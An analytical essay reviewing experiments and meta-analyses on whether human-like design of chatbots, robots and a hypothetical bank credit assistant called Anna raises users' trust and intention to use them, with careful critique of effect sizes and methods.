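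People also respond to a human figure's apparent gender and ethnicity. In another of Qiu's experiments, participants found an adviser more sociable, more competent and more enjoyable when its apparent ethnicity matched their own, and the effect seemed stronger among women. Participants also judged advisers of their own gender to be more competent and more honest. Any photograph the bank gives Anna will suggest a gender and ethnicity, which a printed line would not, so the same design may gain trust from one officer and lose it with another.

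Hess, Fuller and Campbell (2009), in *Designing Interfaces with Social Presence*, found a similar pathway with different features. Giving a recommendation agent an extraverted personality and more vivid communication, through voice and animation, increased its social presence, which in turn increased trust. Extraversion had a stronger effect on social presence when the communication was more vivid. Users' playfulness with computers also affected social presence.

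In *Anthropomorphism and social presence in Human–Virtual service assistant interactions*, Munnukka, Talvitie-Lamberg and Maity (2022) studied a virtual assistant on a real government website. Perceived human-likeness was strongly linked to social presence. People who felt more social presence rated the assistant's recommendations more highly, and those who rated the recommendations more highly trusted the assistant more. These later links depended partly on the conversation's length and on how favourably people already viewed such assistants.

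All these studies, including the laboratory experiments, show only a correlation between social presence and trust. The final outcome in Qiu and Benbasat's model is also only the intention to use the software, so it doesn't show that shoppers bought what the software recommended.

### False health advice in a friendly tone

Sundar returned to these questions 18 years after the chapter, with a chatbot that gave false information. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their plans in advance, with 477 people. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report, describes them as American adults aged 18 to 77. The participants thought they were testing a new health assistant called Aida that used ChatGPT's technology, but its replies came from a script.

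Half of the design varied how conversational Aida was. Only the more conversational version greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. Both versions made false health claims, which stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. One was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry's (2026) Penn State article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

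The other half concerned checking. Some participants had no way to verify the information, some had to press a verification button before they could go on, and some could choose whether to press it. A fourth group saw only a cue. (McVerry describes it as a small icon warning of possible errors, Век as a button that did not work.)

People trusted Aida more when it was more conversational. With roughly 240 people at each level of conversationality, the experiment could usually detect a difference as small as a quarter of a standard deviation, so the increase in trust may have been small. Liao and Sundar attribute it to a weaker *negative machine heuristic*, the perception that machines are mechanistic and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions.

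By contrast, people who checked the information found it less credible and, as a result, trusted Aida less. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did. The cue alone made almost no difference. This null result is weaker evidence than the others, because with about 120 people per option, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations would reach significance only about a third of the time.

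The evidence on checking is strongest where people were randomly assigned to a group that had to check, because those who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did. In that study, too, a warm manner increased agreement with incorrect answers, even though users had fact-checking tools. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, the information Aida gave was false, so the results can't show whether checking would also help people to trust a correct answer.

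### Two beliefs about machines

Trust in Aida rose when it had a human-like manner, which does not fit the simplest reading of the 2008 chapter. On that reading, the manner should have made Aida seem somewhat less objective, and therefore less credible, because whether ginger works better than chemotherapy is a factual matter.

Liao and Sundar's explanation makes sense if people hold both a favourable belief about machines, that they are unbiased, and an unfavourable one, that they are cold and rigid. The chapter mostly concerned the favourable belief, but a conversational manner can also weaken the unfavourable one. Век reports that the conversational style led people to see Aida as less cold and mechanical, which went with more trust, but not as more accurate or objective.

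This changes the prediction for the credit tool. An officer might distrust a bare score because software can't tell that an applicant's income fell while she was caring for a parent. Suppose that Anna's "I've been through the file" eases this worry by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of relief adds 0.4 to credibility. That adds 0.20 to the invented figures above and turns the loss of 0.14 into a gain of 0.06. The effect of human-like design would then depend on which belief the officer holds more strongly, as well as on the kind of content. (Anna's sentence would not, of course, make the software any better at noticing why the income fell.)

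A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the conversational version of Aida remembered what people had told it, and a system that remembers may seem more competent, whether or not it seems human. Sundar told McVerry that answers from generative AI seem "very tailored" because they are specific to the user's question. The experiment combined greetings with memory, so it can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of apparent competence.

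Liao and Sundar's account of the mechanism has also changed. In an earlier abstract of the same experiment, for an International Communication Association conference, they linked the rise in trust to the social presence heuristic and reported that checking weakened the *positive* machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective. The journal article's abstract gives the negative machine heuristic as the mechanism and does not mention social presence.

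Both accounts could be true. Someone who senses a social being is unlikely to describe it as cold and mechanical, so the two measures probably overlap a good deal, and it is hard to tell which feeling mattered. The evidence that a conversational manner raised trust is therefore stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

### Mindful and mindless anthropomorphism

Participants may not know what influenced them. When Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism doesn't explain social responses to computers, they assumed that it is a sincere, conscious belief. Kim and Sundar (2012) asked in *Anthropomorphism of computers* whether it could also be mindless.

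Kim and Sundar used a health website and varied whether it had a human-like agent and how interactive it was. They looked for both mindful responses, in which people knowingly attribute human qualities to the website, and mindless ones, in which people evaluate it in human terms without believing it has human qualities. Someone might call a website friendly, for example, and still deny that it is at all human. They found evidence for the mindless kind and drew implications for how people judge the credibility of a site's information.

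However, a favourable rating in human terms may mean only that someone liked the website. People also call kitchens and typefaces friendly, and we don't take that as evidence of anthropomorphism.

If Kim and Sundar are right, social presence could influence people who would never describe a system as human. Researchers who asked only "How human is it?" would miss this influence, and the second link in the chain would appear to fail. It would also be harder to test the MAIN model by asking people which heuristics they used. Even if a bank's officers all insisted that Anna was just software, the bank could not conclude that the name and photograph had no effect on them.

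## Trust based on judgement and trust based on feeling

An officer who insists that Anna is just software may still feel more at ease with Anna's advice than with a printed line. Feeling at ease is a kind of trust, even if the officer doesn't think the advice is any better. Glikson and Woolley's *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* sorts about 150 empirical studies from 1999 to 2019 by whether they dealt with cognitive trust, which rests on judgement, or emotional trust, which rests on feeling.

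They also sorted the studies by the form the AI took. Robots have a body. Virtual agents have a face, a voice or a name, but no body. Embedded AI, such as the ranking in a search engine, works inside another tool and has no identity of its own. Anna is a virtual agent and the printed line is embedded AI, although the same model produces both.

Glikson and Woolley's review links anthropomorphism specifically to emotional trust, though writers often cite it for the general claim that human-likeness raises trust. For cognitive trust, Glikson and Woolley point to tangibility (whether people can see or touch the system), transparency (whether they can understand how it works), reliability, and "immediacy behaviors", meaning responsive behaviour that makes an exchange feel close. On this account, a bank that gives its model a name and a photograph should expect officers to like the model more,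 but not to think it more accurate. To change their view of its accuracy, the bank would have to show them the model's track record, explain its reasons or improve it.

Anthropomorphism and immediacy behaviours overlap somewhat, because human-like design often includes a responsive manner. Anna's question about the officer's morning could count as either, and according to the review, each should produce a different kind of trust.

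A face should not affect cognitive trust, because it contains no information about how often the system is right. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* used this argument to predict that people might say they trusted the same automated adviser more when it appeared as a realistic humanoid robot than as a disembodied camera eye, but that the robot's appearance would not help them tell good advice from bad. The study found that meaningful communication helped people match their trust to the system's reliability, but superficial human-likeness did not.

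People don't always keep the two kinds of trust separate, though. In *Brains or Beauty*, virtual agents that differed in reliability and physical attractiveness helped people with a question-and-answer search task. In the questionnaires, attractiveness affected people's trust in an agent, and how accurate they thought it was, more than reliability did. People's feelings about an agent's looks seem to have affected their judgement of its accuracy. Attractiveness is not the same as human-likeness, but a bank that adds a photograph of a person to its software will probably choose someone attractive.

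Human-like design may also change what people base their trust on. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes a study in which warmth produced more trust than competence when a chatbot was human-like, and the reverse was true when it was machine-like. If loan officers respond in the same way, they could trust Anna and the printed line equally on average, but their trust in Anna would depend more on its manner, which the bank can improve without improving the advice.

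### Which trust the questionnaires measure

Glikson and Woolley criticise the research they reviewed for measuring trust in many different ways and for relying too much on short experiments with small samples. Trust probably develops differently over longer periods, in real workplaces where more is at stake.

Differences in what researchers measure could also distort comparisons of the two kinds of trust across studies. Suppose researchers who study faces and voices mostly ask whether people like a system, while those who study error rates mostly ask whether people think it is competent. A reviewer would then find human-likeness linked to emotional trust and reliability linked to cognitive trust, even if human-likeness and reliability each affected both kinds of trust.

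Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give some grounds for this worry. They examined 45 questionnaire studies of trust in AI and found that definitions and measures varied widely, and that the kind of trust a study focused on generally fitted how human-like its system was. That choice is sensible within a single study, but it makes the studies hard to compare.

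One of the 45 studies separated "human-like" trust from trust in a system's functionality. Both were associated with a stronger intention to use AI, but trust in functionality had the larger total effect. If human-likeness mainly raises emotional trust, it may mainly raise the kind that matters less for use. Aquilino and colleagues suggest that cognitive trust matters most when the risk is high, because people then want to be fairly certain that the system will succeed. If this hypothesis is correct, giving an AI a name and a photograph would be less useful for loans than for film recommendations.

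Another of the 45 contradicts the idea that social presence increases trust. People felt less social presence when a machine appeared to be making the decisions, and lower social presence went with less uncertainty and more trust.

### Both kinds of trust in one experiment

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) measured both kinds of trust in the same people, which avoids the problem of comparing different studies. The 1,256 participants, over 90% of them in the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and received a specific recommendation. The chatbot had a computer image or a photograph of a person, a code ("bot#156") or the name "David", and a procedural or friendly manner. The researchers tested all eight combinations of these features.

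The friendly manner had the largest effect on perceived human-likeness, adding 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the photograph and only 0.01 for the name. People rated the version with all three human-like features 0.57 points higher than the version with none (*d* = 0.35), which is close to the effect Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found with their chatbot.

Neither kind of trust differed detectably between the eight versions of the chatbot. But people who perceived it as more human trusted it more, whichever version they had. Perceived human-likeness correlated at 0.59 with emotional trust and 0.39 with cognitive trust.

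The two kinds of trust also correlated with each other, at 0.45, so some of the link between human-likeness and cognitive trust could come from emotional trust. Based on these three correlations, human-likeness would correlate with cognitive trust at only about 0.17 among people with the same level of emotional trust, but would still correlate with emotional trust at about 0.50 among people with the same level of cognitive trust. Glikson and Woolley described the same pattern, and here a difference between studies can't explain it.

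These are still correlations, and the study detected no effect of design on trust. Reani and colleagues propose that design affects trust only indirectly, through how human each person finds the chatbot, which would make the effect small. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.40 points more emotional trust, so the most human-like version should have added 0.57 × 0.40 = 0.23 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. With roughly 157 people per version, a comparison of the two extreme versions would miss an effect of that size more than half the time.

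The other possibility is that design did not raise trust, and that people inclined to trust the chatbot gave it high ratings for everything. The results fit either explanation, but they make a large effect of design unlikely.

### Trust and perceived risk

In Mayer and colleagues' account, people act on trust when it exceeds the risk they perceive. Human-like design could therefore make people more willing to act by making the action seem less risky, even if it didn't raise trust. Reani and colleagues asked participants how risky it would be to follow the chatbot's recommendation.

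People with more cognitive trust saw less risk. Among people with equal cognitive trust who found the chatbot equally human, those with more emotional trust saw slightly more risk. The regressions support the claim that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing cognitive trust, but not the claim in the paper's abstract that it also does so by increasing emotional trust. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human thought the investment slightly riskier (correlation of 0.10).

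The results also depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among those who thought they knew little, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.09 points less perceived risk through cognitive trust. It had almost no direct link with risk (0.04 points more, which could be chance). Among those who thought they knew more, the reduction through cognitive trust was only 0.06 points, and the direct link was an increase of 0.16. (The indirect link in this group is positive according to the abstract, but negative, though weaker, in the results.) Combining the direct and indirect links, perceived risk fell by about 0.05 points for people who thought they knew little and rose by about 0.10 for those who thought they knew more.

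These are tiny amounts on a seven-point scale, and the fullest model explained only 7% of the variation in perceived risk. The difference between the groups is still relevant to the bank, because loan officers are not novices. Reani and colleagues suggest that an emotional tone can make financial advice seem more like a sales pitch than a calculation, and that people who know the subject may penalise warmth more. But participants rated their own knowledge, so some of the "knowledgeable" group may only have been confident.

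According to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026), Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his team analysed survey answers from 277 voice assistant users. Greater human-likeness was associated with more enjoyment, and more enjoyment was associated with less perceived security risk and less intention to stop using the assistant. Human-likeness did not reduce perceived risk directly.

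Chen argues that users can't easily assess the technology behind a voice assistant, so they go by how comfortable they feel with it. Perceived risk also fell more and more steeply as people felt more comfortable. If he is right, emotional trust adds to cognitive trust and also partly replaces the judgement on which cognitive trust should rest.

The two studies asked about different dangers, which may explain why good feeling went with less perceived risk in one and slightly more in the other. The security risk of a voice assistant comes from the assistant itself, and it may be hard to like a device while suspecting it of leaking your conversations. The risk of an investment comes largely from the market, and a pleasant adviser doesn't make the market safer. For a customer, the risk of taking Anna's advice on loans is more like the investment risk, while the risk of telling Anna about their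 debts is closer to the voice assistant's security risk.

The Kansas survey can't show that human-like design causes people to disregard security risks, despite the headline, because the researchers did not assign participants a more or less human-like assistant. People who worry about eavesdropping probably enjoy their assistants less, so perceived risk may influence enjoyment rather than the reverse. The sample also consisted of users, so it left out people worried enough to avoid voice assistants altogether. The survey measured perceived risk and intentions, so it doesn't show that anyone took fewer precautions.

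Reani and colleagues' experiment has some of the same limits, because they randomised only the chatbot's design. They acknowledge that their results "suggest but do not prove" that trust reduces perceived risk. They also note that, because they did not measure trust before the conversation, the ratings may partly reflect people's earlier experience with AI.

### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested whether human-like features raise trust in a self-driving car. They measured bodily reactions, which is one way to avoid relying on what people say. They expected the features to raise cognitive trust, reasoning that people trust a thoughtful doctor more than a thoughtless one, so a machine that seems to have a mind should seem better at its job.

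Researchers randomly assigned 100 people to three versions of a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and given a female gender, and a recorded human voice gave the explanations.

Everyone drove for about six minutes and then answered questions about the car. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. Waytz and colleagues had made this crash almost impossible to avoid. They recorded how much each person's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched videos and rated how startled people looked. The researchers took calmness as a sign of trust.

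People thought Iris had more of a mind than the plain self-driving car (*d* = 0.65), and they were calmer in the crash with Iris (*d* = 0.68). They also blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash (*d* = 0.44). They trusted Iris more on an index that combined the questionnaire answers and the bodily reactions (*d* = 0.48).

On the questionnaire alone, people did not report liking or trusting Iris significantly more than the plain self-driving car. Judging from the averages, stated trust was about 0.3 standard deviations higher for Iris, but a study with about 33 people per group would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time. Iris may therefore have raised stated trust, but the experiment doesn't establish that, and the significant result for overall trust depends a good deal on heart rate and startle.

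The stated-trust questions covered safety, confidence and willingness to give up control, which are close to cognitive trust. Staying calm in a crash seems closer to comfort, and so to emotional trust. It may not indicate trust at all, because a pleasant recorded voice could relax people who have no opinion of the car's driving. The two bodily measures correlated at only 0.28, and people in the plain self-driving car were no calmer than people driving themselves, although they said they trusted their car far more. The experiment was designed to show an effect on cognitive trust, but its clearest result better fits Glikson and Woolley's conclusion about emotional trust.

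Waytz and colleagues also reported that perceived human-likeness statistically accounted for the differences in trust. They measured human-likeness by asking participants how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A self-driving car needs all of these abilities to drive well, so the scale partly measured competence. The analysis also included the ordinary car, which can't plan anything, so much of the link between human-likeness and trust may come from the difference between a car that drives itself and one that doesn't.

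*Appearance of a Robot Affects the Impact of its Behaviour* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2016) reports an effect in the opposite direction. People interacted repeatedly with robots that differed in appearance and behaviour, and judged the highly human-like robot less trustworthy and less empathetic than the machine-like one. The lower empathy rating casts some doubt even on the narrower claim that human-likeness raises emotional trust.

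Iris had a human voice but no human face or body, so it was less likely than a lifelike robot to fall into the uncanny valley. If that explains the difference, a photograph and a first name are fairly safe for the bank, but a lifelike video of Anna talking might not be. It is hard to say where the uncanny valley begins. *Driving With Agents*, a later study of in-car assistants, describes findings on the best level of human-likeness as inconsistent.

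### When the advice is wrong

The crash in the simulator was the other driver's fault, so we can't tell from it what would have happened to trust if Iris had made a mistake. Glikson and Woolley's account of how trust changes over time suggests that human-like design would make the loss of trust worse, because a human-like virtual agent raises expectations and trust falls when its competence doesn't match them. An officer who reads "I've been through the file" may expect Anna to have noticed the letter explaining a gap in the applicant's employment, and will be disappointed to find that it hadn't.

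*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers broke down less easily, which the researchers call "trust resilience", and the difference was larger when people were more uncertain. When the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might, for example by apologising, the differences between them largely disappeared. A bank could therefore get much of this resilience from a plain computer that apologises.

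Resilience is not necessarily a benefit. The advice in these experiments was getting worse, so people had good reason to trust it less. If the bank's model becomes inaccurate after a change in the economy, the bank should want its officers to notice quickly.

A later replication casts doubt on the finding. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words, first alone and then with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer. Each adviser's reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50% and finally zero. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

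This doesn't settle the matter, because every participant dealt with all four advisers, and someone who has watched one adviser fail completely may be less forgiving of the next. If the researchers divided the words evenly, people also had only about six words with each adviser at each level of reliability. An officer who has worked with Anna for a year would have much more experience to go on.

Disappointed expectations and resilience sound contradictory, but both could be true. A simple rule shows how:

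change in trust = *k* × (observed accuracy − expected accuracy)

*k* is how strongly a person reacts to the difference. Glikson and Woolley's account implies that human-like design raises expected accuracy, while trust resilience implies that it lowers *k*, at least for bad news. Suppose officers expect Anna to be right 90% of the time and the printed line 80% of the time, but both are right 70% of the time. Anna falls short by 20 points and the printed line by 10. If *k* is the same for both, trust in Anna falls twice as far. If *k* is a third as large for Anna, trust in Anna falls less than trust in the printed line.

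### Whether disappointment still applies

The studies in Glikson and Woolley's review predate modern chatbots, from a time when virtual agents with realistic faces often could not hold a convincing conversation. Language models now converse fluently and can do much skilled work. The gap between how competent a human-like system seems and how competent it is must therefore be smaller for many tasks, and for some the system may now be more competent than it seems.

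Under the simple rule, disappointment would then disappear, but human-like design might also lose some of its advantage. If both versions of the bank's system are right 95% of the time, Anna exceeds expectations by 5 points and the printed line by 15, so trust in both rises, but trust in the printed line rises more. Officers would end up judging the two versions mostly by their record, which is the same.

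Disappointment could also persist, because people may expect more of AI as it improves. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, using an AI system weakened the companion video's effect on perceived abilities. But that system was designed to make errors and people used it only once, so the result is only weak evidence about trust over months.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes a survey of long-standing users in which those who saw their virtual assistant as more human-like trusted its integrity more. Surveys like this don't help much here, because people whose assistants disappointed them may have already stopped using them and so be missing from the results.

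Following the same people from their first day with a system would give better evidence. A bank could randomly assign officers to Anna or the printed line for six months, and give half of each group a more accurate model than the other half. Before starting, the officers would say how often they expected the advice to be right. The researchers would then measure trust every month and record how often the officers followed the advice.

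If the older account still holds, trust in Anna should start higher but lose its lead, and lose it fastest with the less accurate model. If human-like design makes trust resilient, Anna's lead should instead grow as the less accurate model makes more mistakes. If trust in Anna falls steadily with the more accurate model, that would show that even a capable system can disappoint people.

All of this assumes that officers find out when the advice was wrong, but with loans they often don't. If Anna recommends approval and the borrower stops paying, the officer will eventually hear about it. But if Anna recommends refusal and the officer agrees, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random selection of the applicants Anna recommended refusing.

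## What the pooled studies show about trust and willingness to use

The experiments with the self-driving car Iris and the investment chatbot had different results for trust, but each tested one kind of machine on one task. A meta-analysis combines many such studies to estimate the average result and how much results vary. The meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues, which people often cite for the claim that human-like AI does better, pools 108 samples from 71 studies, with 11,053 people in all. It covers "service robots", which here include chatbots and voice assistants as well as robots with bodies.

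The meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues measures how human-like people perceived the AI to be, rather than how it was designed. Its main outcome is people's intention to use the AI, which doesn't show whether they would rely on it. Blut and colleagues could not examine purchases or willingness to pay because the data did not exist, and they note that few of the studies measured customers' actual behaviour.

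### The average and the spread

These are the average correlations between perceived human-likeness and five other ratings:

| Rating | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Range between settings | Correlations pooled | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.80 | 26 | 2,343 |
| Use intention | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.48 | 30 | 2,160 |
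| Usefulness | 0.32 | 0.26 to 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.53 | 27 | 4,699 |
| Social presence | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.46 | −0.04 to 0.51 | 4 | 601 |
| Trust | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.38 | −0.40 to 0.78 | 24 | 2,365 |

The averages are corrected for imprecise questionnaires, which make two quantities look less closely related than they are. Blut and colleagues estimated what perfectly reliable questionnaires would find by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. For use intention, this raised the average from 0.31 to 0.35.

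People who find a machine more human are more willing to use it in nearly every setting researchers have studied. Even at the lower end of the range between settings, the correlation is 0.23. The overall correlation is moderate, leaving 88% of the variation in use intention unexplained, and it is based on 2,160 people rather than the full 11,053 because most of the samples did not provide it.

Trust has the lowest average in the table and by far the widest range between settings. Its confidence interval, 0.00 to 0.38, means the average link could be practically zero or about as strong as the link with use intention. The range between settings (the credibility interval), −0.40 to 0.78, implies that people who found the machine more human trusted it a good deal less in some settings and much more in others.

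That range should contain about 80% of settings, because its limits match 0.19 ± 1.28 × 0.46, where 0.46 is the estimated standard deviation of the true correlations. The correlations probably don't follow a bell curve. If they did, roughly a third of settings would have a negative one. The distribution has a long negative tail, and the plain average of the 24 correlations is 0.35, while the average that gives larger samples more weight is only 0.17. Most studies therefore seem to have found a moderate positive link, and a few, at least one of them large, seem to have found a strongly negative one.

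The link between seeming human and trust may depend partly on the type of service. In services that process information, such as banking and financial advice, the average correlation was −0.19, compared with 0.55 in other services. In "critical" services, those important to the customer, it was −0.05, compared with 0.49 in the rest. On these figures, bank customers who find Anna more human would trust it slightly less. But banking counts as both critical and information-processing, so the two comparisons are not independent, and one or two large studies could have produced both results.

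Blut and colleagues also pooled measures of cognitive and emotional trust. Glikson and Woolley concluded that human-likeness is linked mainly to emotional trust. If so, some of the spread in results may only reflect which kind of trust each study measured.

The high correlation with intelligence is less impressive than it looks. Perceived human-likeness correlated even more strongly with how alive the machine seemed, at 0.85, and the range across settings for that correlation extends to 1.02, which is impossible. People evidently treated "human" and "alive" as nearly the same question. The Godspeed questionnaire asks about both, as well as intelligence, likability and safety, so anyone generally impressed by a robot would tend to rate it highly on all of them.

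### Why people want to use a machine that seems human

To find out why perceived human-likeness goes with use intention, Blut and colleagues fitted three structural models, which estimate several regressions together. One model tested a standard idea in technology research, that people use what they find useful and easy. Human-likeness was associated with ease of use (0.39) and usefulness (0.14), ease of use with usefulness (0.51), and both with use intention (0.18 for ease, 0.71 for usefulness). The indirect link is therefore:

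(0.14 + 0.39 × 0.51) × 0.71 + 0.39 × 0.18 ≈ 0.31

The total was 0.43, so nearly three quarters of it ran through usefulness and ease of use. Someone who finds Anna humanlike may want to use Anna mainly because asking it a question seems easier than figuring out a form.

None of the three models includes trust or social presence. Blut and colleagues included a rating only if they had at least three correlations between it and each of the other ratings, which presumably excluded both. They nevertheless call social presence a vital mediator in their discussion. The meta-analysis did not test the chain from human-likeness through social presence and trust to use, so it can't be cited as evidence for that chain.

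The models produced other odd results. In one, people with more computer anxiety found robots considerably more useful, and in another they felt more rapport with robots. The models use correlations from different studies of different people, so the combined set doesn't describe any real group and can contain relationships that wouldn't appear in any single study.

*A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 65 articles on AI assistants and found an average correlation of 0.41 between trust and use intention. Multiplying that by 0.19, the correlation between human-likeness and trust, gives 0.08 as the part of the link between human-likeness and use intention that could run through trust. That is less than a quarter of the full correlation of 0.35. The estimate is rough because the two sets of pooled studies cover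 different machines, but most of people's greater willingness to use human-like machines must come from something other than trust.

### From a feature to trust

A bank that buys Anna can change its features, but not directly how human people find it. The calculation for the bank therefore needs one more link. In the service-robot pool, non-physical features such as voice, gesture and emotional expression correlated at 0.35 with perceived human-likeness. (Physical features, such as a head or a face, correlated at 0.51.) If those features affected trust only by making the machine seem more human, their correlation with trust would be:

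0.35 × 0.19 ≈ 0.07

That is less than half of 1% of the variation in trust. If equal numbers of officers used Anna and the printed line, the difference in trust would be about 0.13 standard deviations, and the bank would need roughly 900 officers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect would be smaller if it also had to pass through social presence. Zhang and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.44 between social presence and trust, so the longer product is 0.35 × 0.23 × 0.44, or about 0.04.

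All this assumes that both relationships are causal and linear. It also assumes that the two averages hold for the same people in the same setting, although they come from different studies.

The most doubtful assumption is that design features have their effect only by making a system seem human. A clear, fluent voice might make a system seem competent without making it seem human, and the true effect would then be larger than 0.07. A photograph might weaken the belief that machines are objective, which would make the effect smaller or even negative. Results also vary widely between settings. Replacing the average of 0.19 with the lower and upper limits of its range across settings gives products of −0.14 and 0.27.

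Still, a positive effect of design on trust this small would fit the null results of both chatbot experiments, although a large one would not. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' test of their cross-country chatbot ruled out only differences larger than 0.2 standard deviations in how many points people entrusted to it, and the investment chatbot study had far too few people per version to detect an effect of 0.13.

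### The uncanny valley

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the idea of the uncanny valley in 1970. He suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but that liking drops sharply when a robot is almost human, because its remaining faults become disturbing, and recovers when a robot is indistinguishable from a person. One of his examples was an artificial hand that seems real until someone shakes it and finds it cold.

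Blut and colleagues found little sign that greater human-likeness makes people less willing to use some machines, as Mori's uncanny valley would imply. They tested whether the relationship between human-likeness and intention to use was curved, and concluded that it was a straight line. The average correlation between human-likeness and negative feelings, such as eeriness and threat, was 0.00. They advised managers not to worry that an uncanny valley would put customers off.

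It is unclear whether any of the machines was humanlike enough to fall into the uncanny valley. The test for a curve used average human-likeness scores from 22 correlations, converted to a common seven-point scale and split into three groups. The "high" group started at 3.72, which is below the middle of the scale, while Mori's drop comes near the top. The pool does include research on androids, robots built to look like people, but a study's average score can hide one very lifelike machine among several plainer ones.

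The test was also not very sensitive. The difference between the three groups was just short of statistical significance (*p* of about 0.06). In a separate regression, the link between human-likeness and use intention was weaker for machines that scored as more human, as Mori's idea implies, but this result was not significant either.

The result for negative feelings is based on only six correlations, and opposite effects can average to zero. In one of the pooled studies, customers served by a humanoid robot felt eeriness and a threat to their human identity, and responded more negatively to the robot.

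So the pooled studies give good reason to think that moderately human-like machines don't generally repel people, which is fairly reassuring for a chatbot with a name and a photograph. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang, 2023), which covered 42 articles, also found that human-likeness did not increase negative attitudes. But the pooled studies provide almost no information about very lifelike machines, and neither finding shows how the bank's officers would react to a video of Anna that they could barely distinguish from a colleague.

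### Does the type of service matter?

Blut and colleagues also found that the link between human likeness and intention to use varied by type of service. It was stronger in critical services (0.43 against 0.30 in others) and in information-processing services (0.49 against 0.30). It was weaker in services that handle customers' belongings, such as cleaning and storage (0.17 against 0.36), and in those aimed at the mind, such as education and entertainment (0.28 against 0.42). The link was also stronger for robots with a female name, look or voice (0.52 against 0.31).

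Each of these comparisons covers one characteristic, but the characteristics tend to occur together. If most studies of banking chatbots were recent, for example, a difference due to the year could look like a difference due to banking. Blut and colleagues therefore entered ten characteristics together in a metaregression, a regression in which each data point is a correlation from the pool.

The differences for female robots and for services that handle belongings remained. Later studies also still found stronger links, by about 0.06 a year. The difference for education and entertainment was borderline. The differences for critical and information-processing services disappeared. Their estimates were 0.01 and −0.11, neither significantly different from zero, and the estimate for information processing was in the opposite direction from before.

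The metaregression is not conclusive, because it estimates ten effects from only 30 correlations. Its characteristics explained 73% of the variation, but ten random characteristics would be expected to explain about a third of it by chance. The uncertainty range for critical services includes the original gap of 0.13, while the range for information processing excludes the original gap of 0.19.

Blut and colleagues nevertheless recommend human-like machines for critical services and for banking, which the metaregression doesn't support. Their figures for trust in those services, −0.05 and −0.19, point the other way. It is possible for customers to be keener to use a human-like banking assistant while trusting it less, perhaps because it is pleasanter than the alternative, but the evidence is too thin to tell. ("Critical" here includes hotel bookings, so it is in any case a loose guide to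 decisions such as refusing someone a loan.)

### Studies that nobody published

Publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results more often than dull ones, can also inflate a pooled average. One check is the fail-safe number, which is how many missing studies with no effect it would take to make the average barely significant. By convention, an average counts as robust if this number exceeds five times the number of pooled correlations, plus ten.

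The fail-safe number for use intention is 2,083, far above the threshold of 160, but the number for trust is only 23, well below its threshold of 130. Blut and colleagues note that 15 of their 23 significant averages passed this test and consider the results robust, but the average for trust is among the eight that failed.

Passing the fail-safe test would not have proved much either. The fail-safe number assumes that the missing studies average zero, so a few missing studies with negative effects would lower the pooled average more than the number implies. The number also shows only whether an average is significant, not how large it is. Correcting for publication bias could halve the average for use intention and still leave it clearly significant.

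Another check was a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its sample size. Results from small studies vary widely, so if researchers have left the disappointing ones unpublished, one side of the plot will look empty. Blut and colleagues report that their plots were symmetrical. This symmetry is harder to interpret for trust, because the true correlations vary so much between studies that this variation also affects the plot's shape, along with chance and missing studies.

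Blut and colleagues also compared published with unpublished studies, which is a more informative check for publication bias. The average correlation with use intention was 0.31 in published studies and 0.57 in unpublished ones. Publication bias would normally produce the opposite pattern. There were only six unpublished correlations, and the difference did not hold in the metaregression, but it makes publication bias a less likely explanation for the link with use intention. For trust, the average was higher in published studies (0.23 against 0.06), as expected under publication bias.

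### Other meta-analyses

An early paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), reported an average correlation of 0.26 and an average experimental effect of *d* = 0.71. These averages cover everything researchers thought might affect trust, including the person, the surroundings and how well the robot performed. Human-likeness was one of many factors, and its own effect on trust was rather weak and not significant, according to Blut and colleagues.

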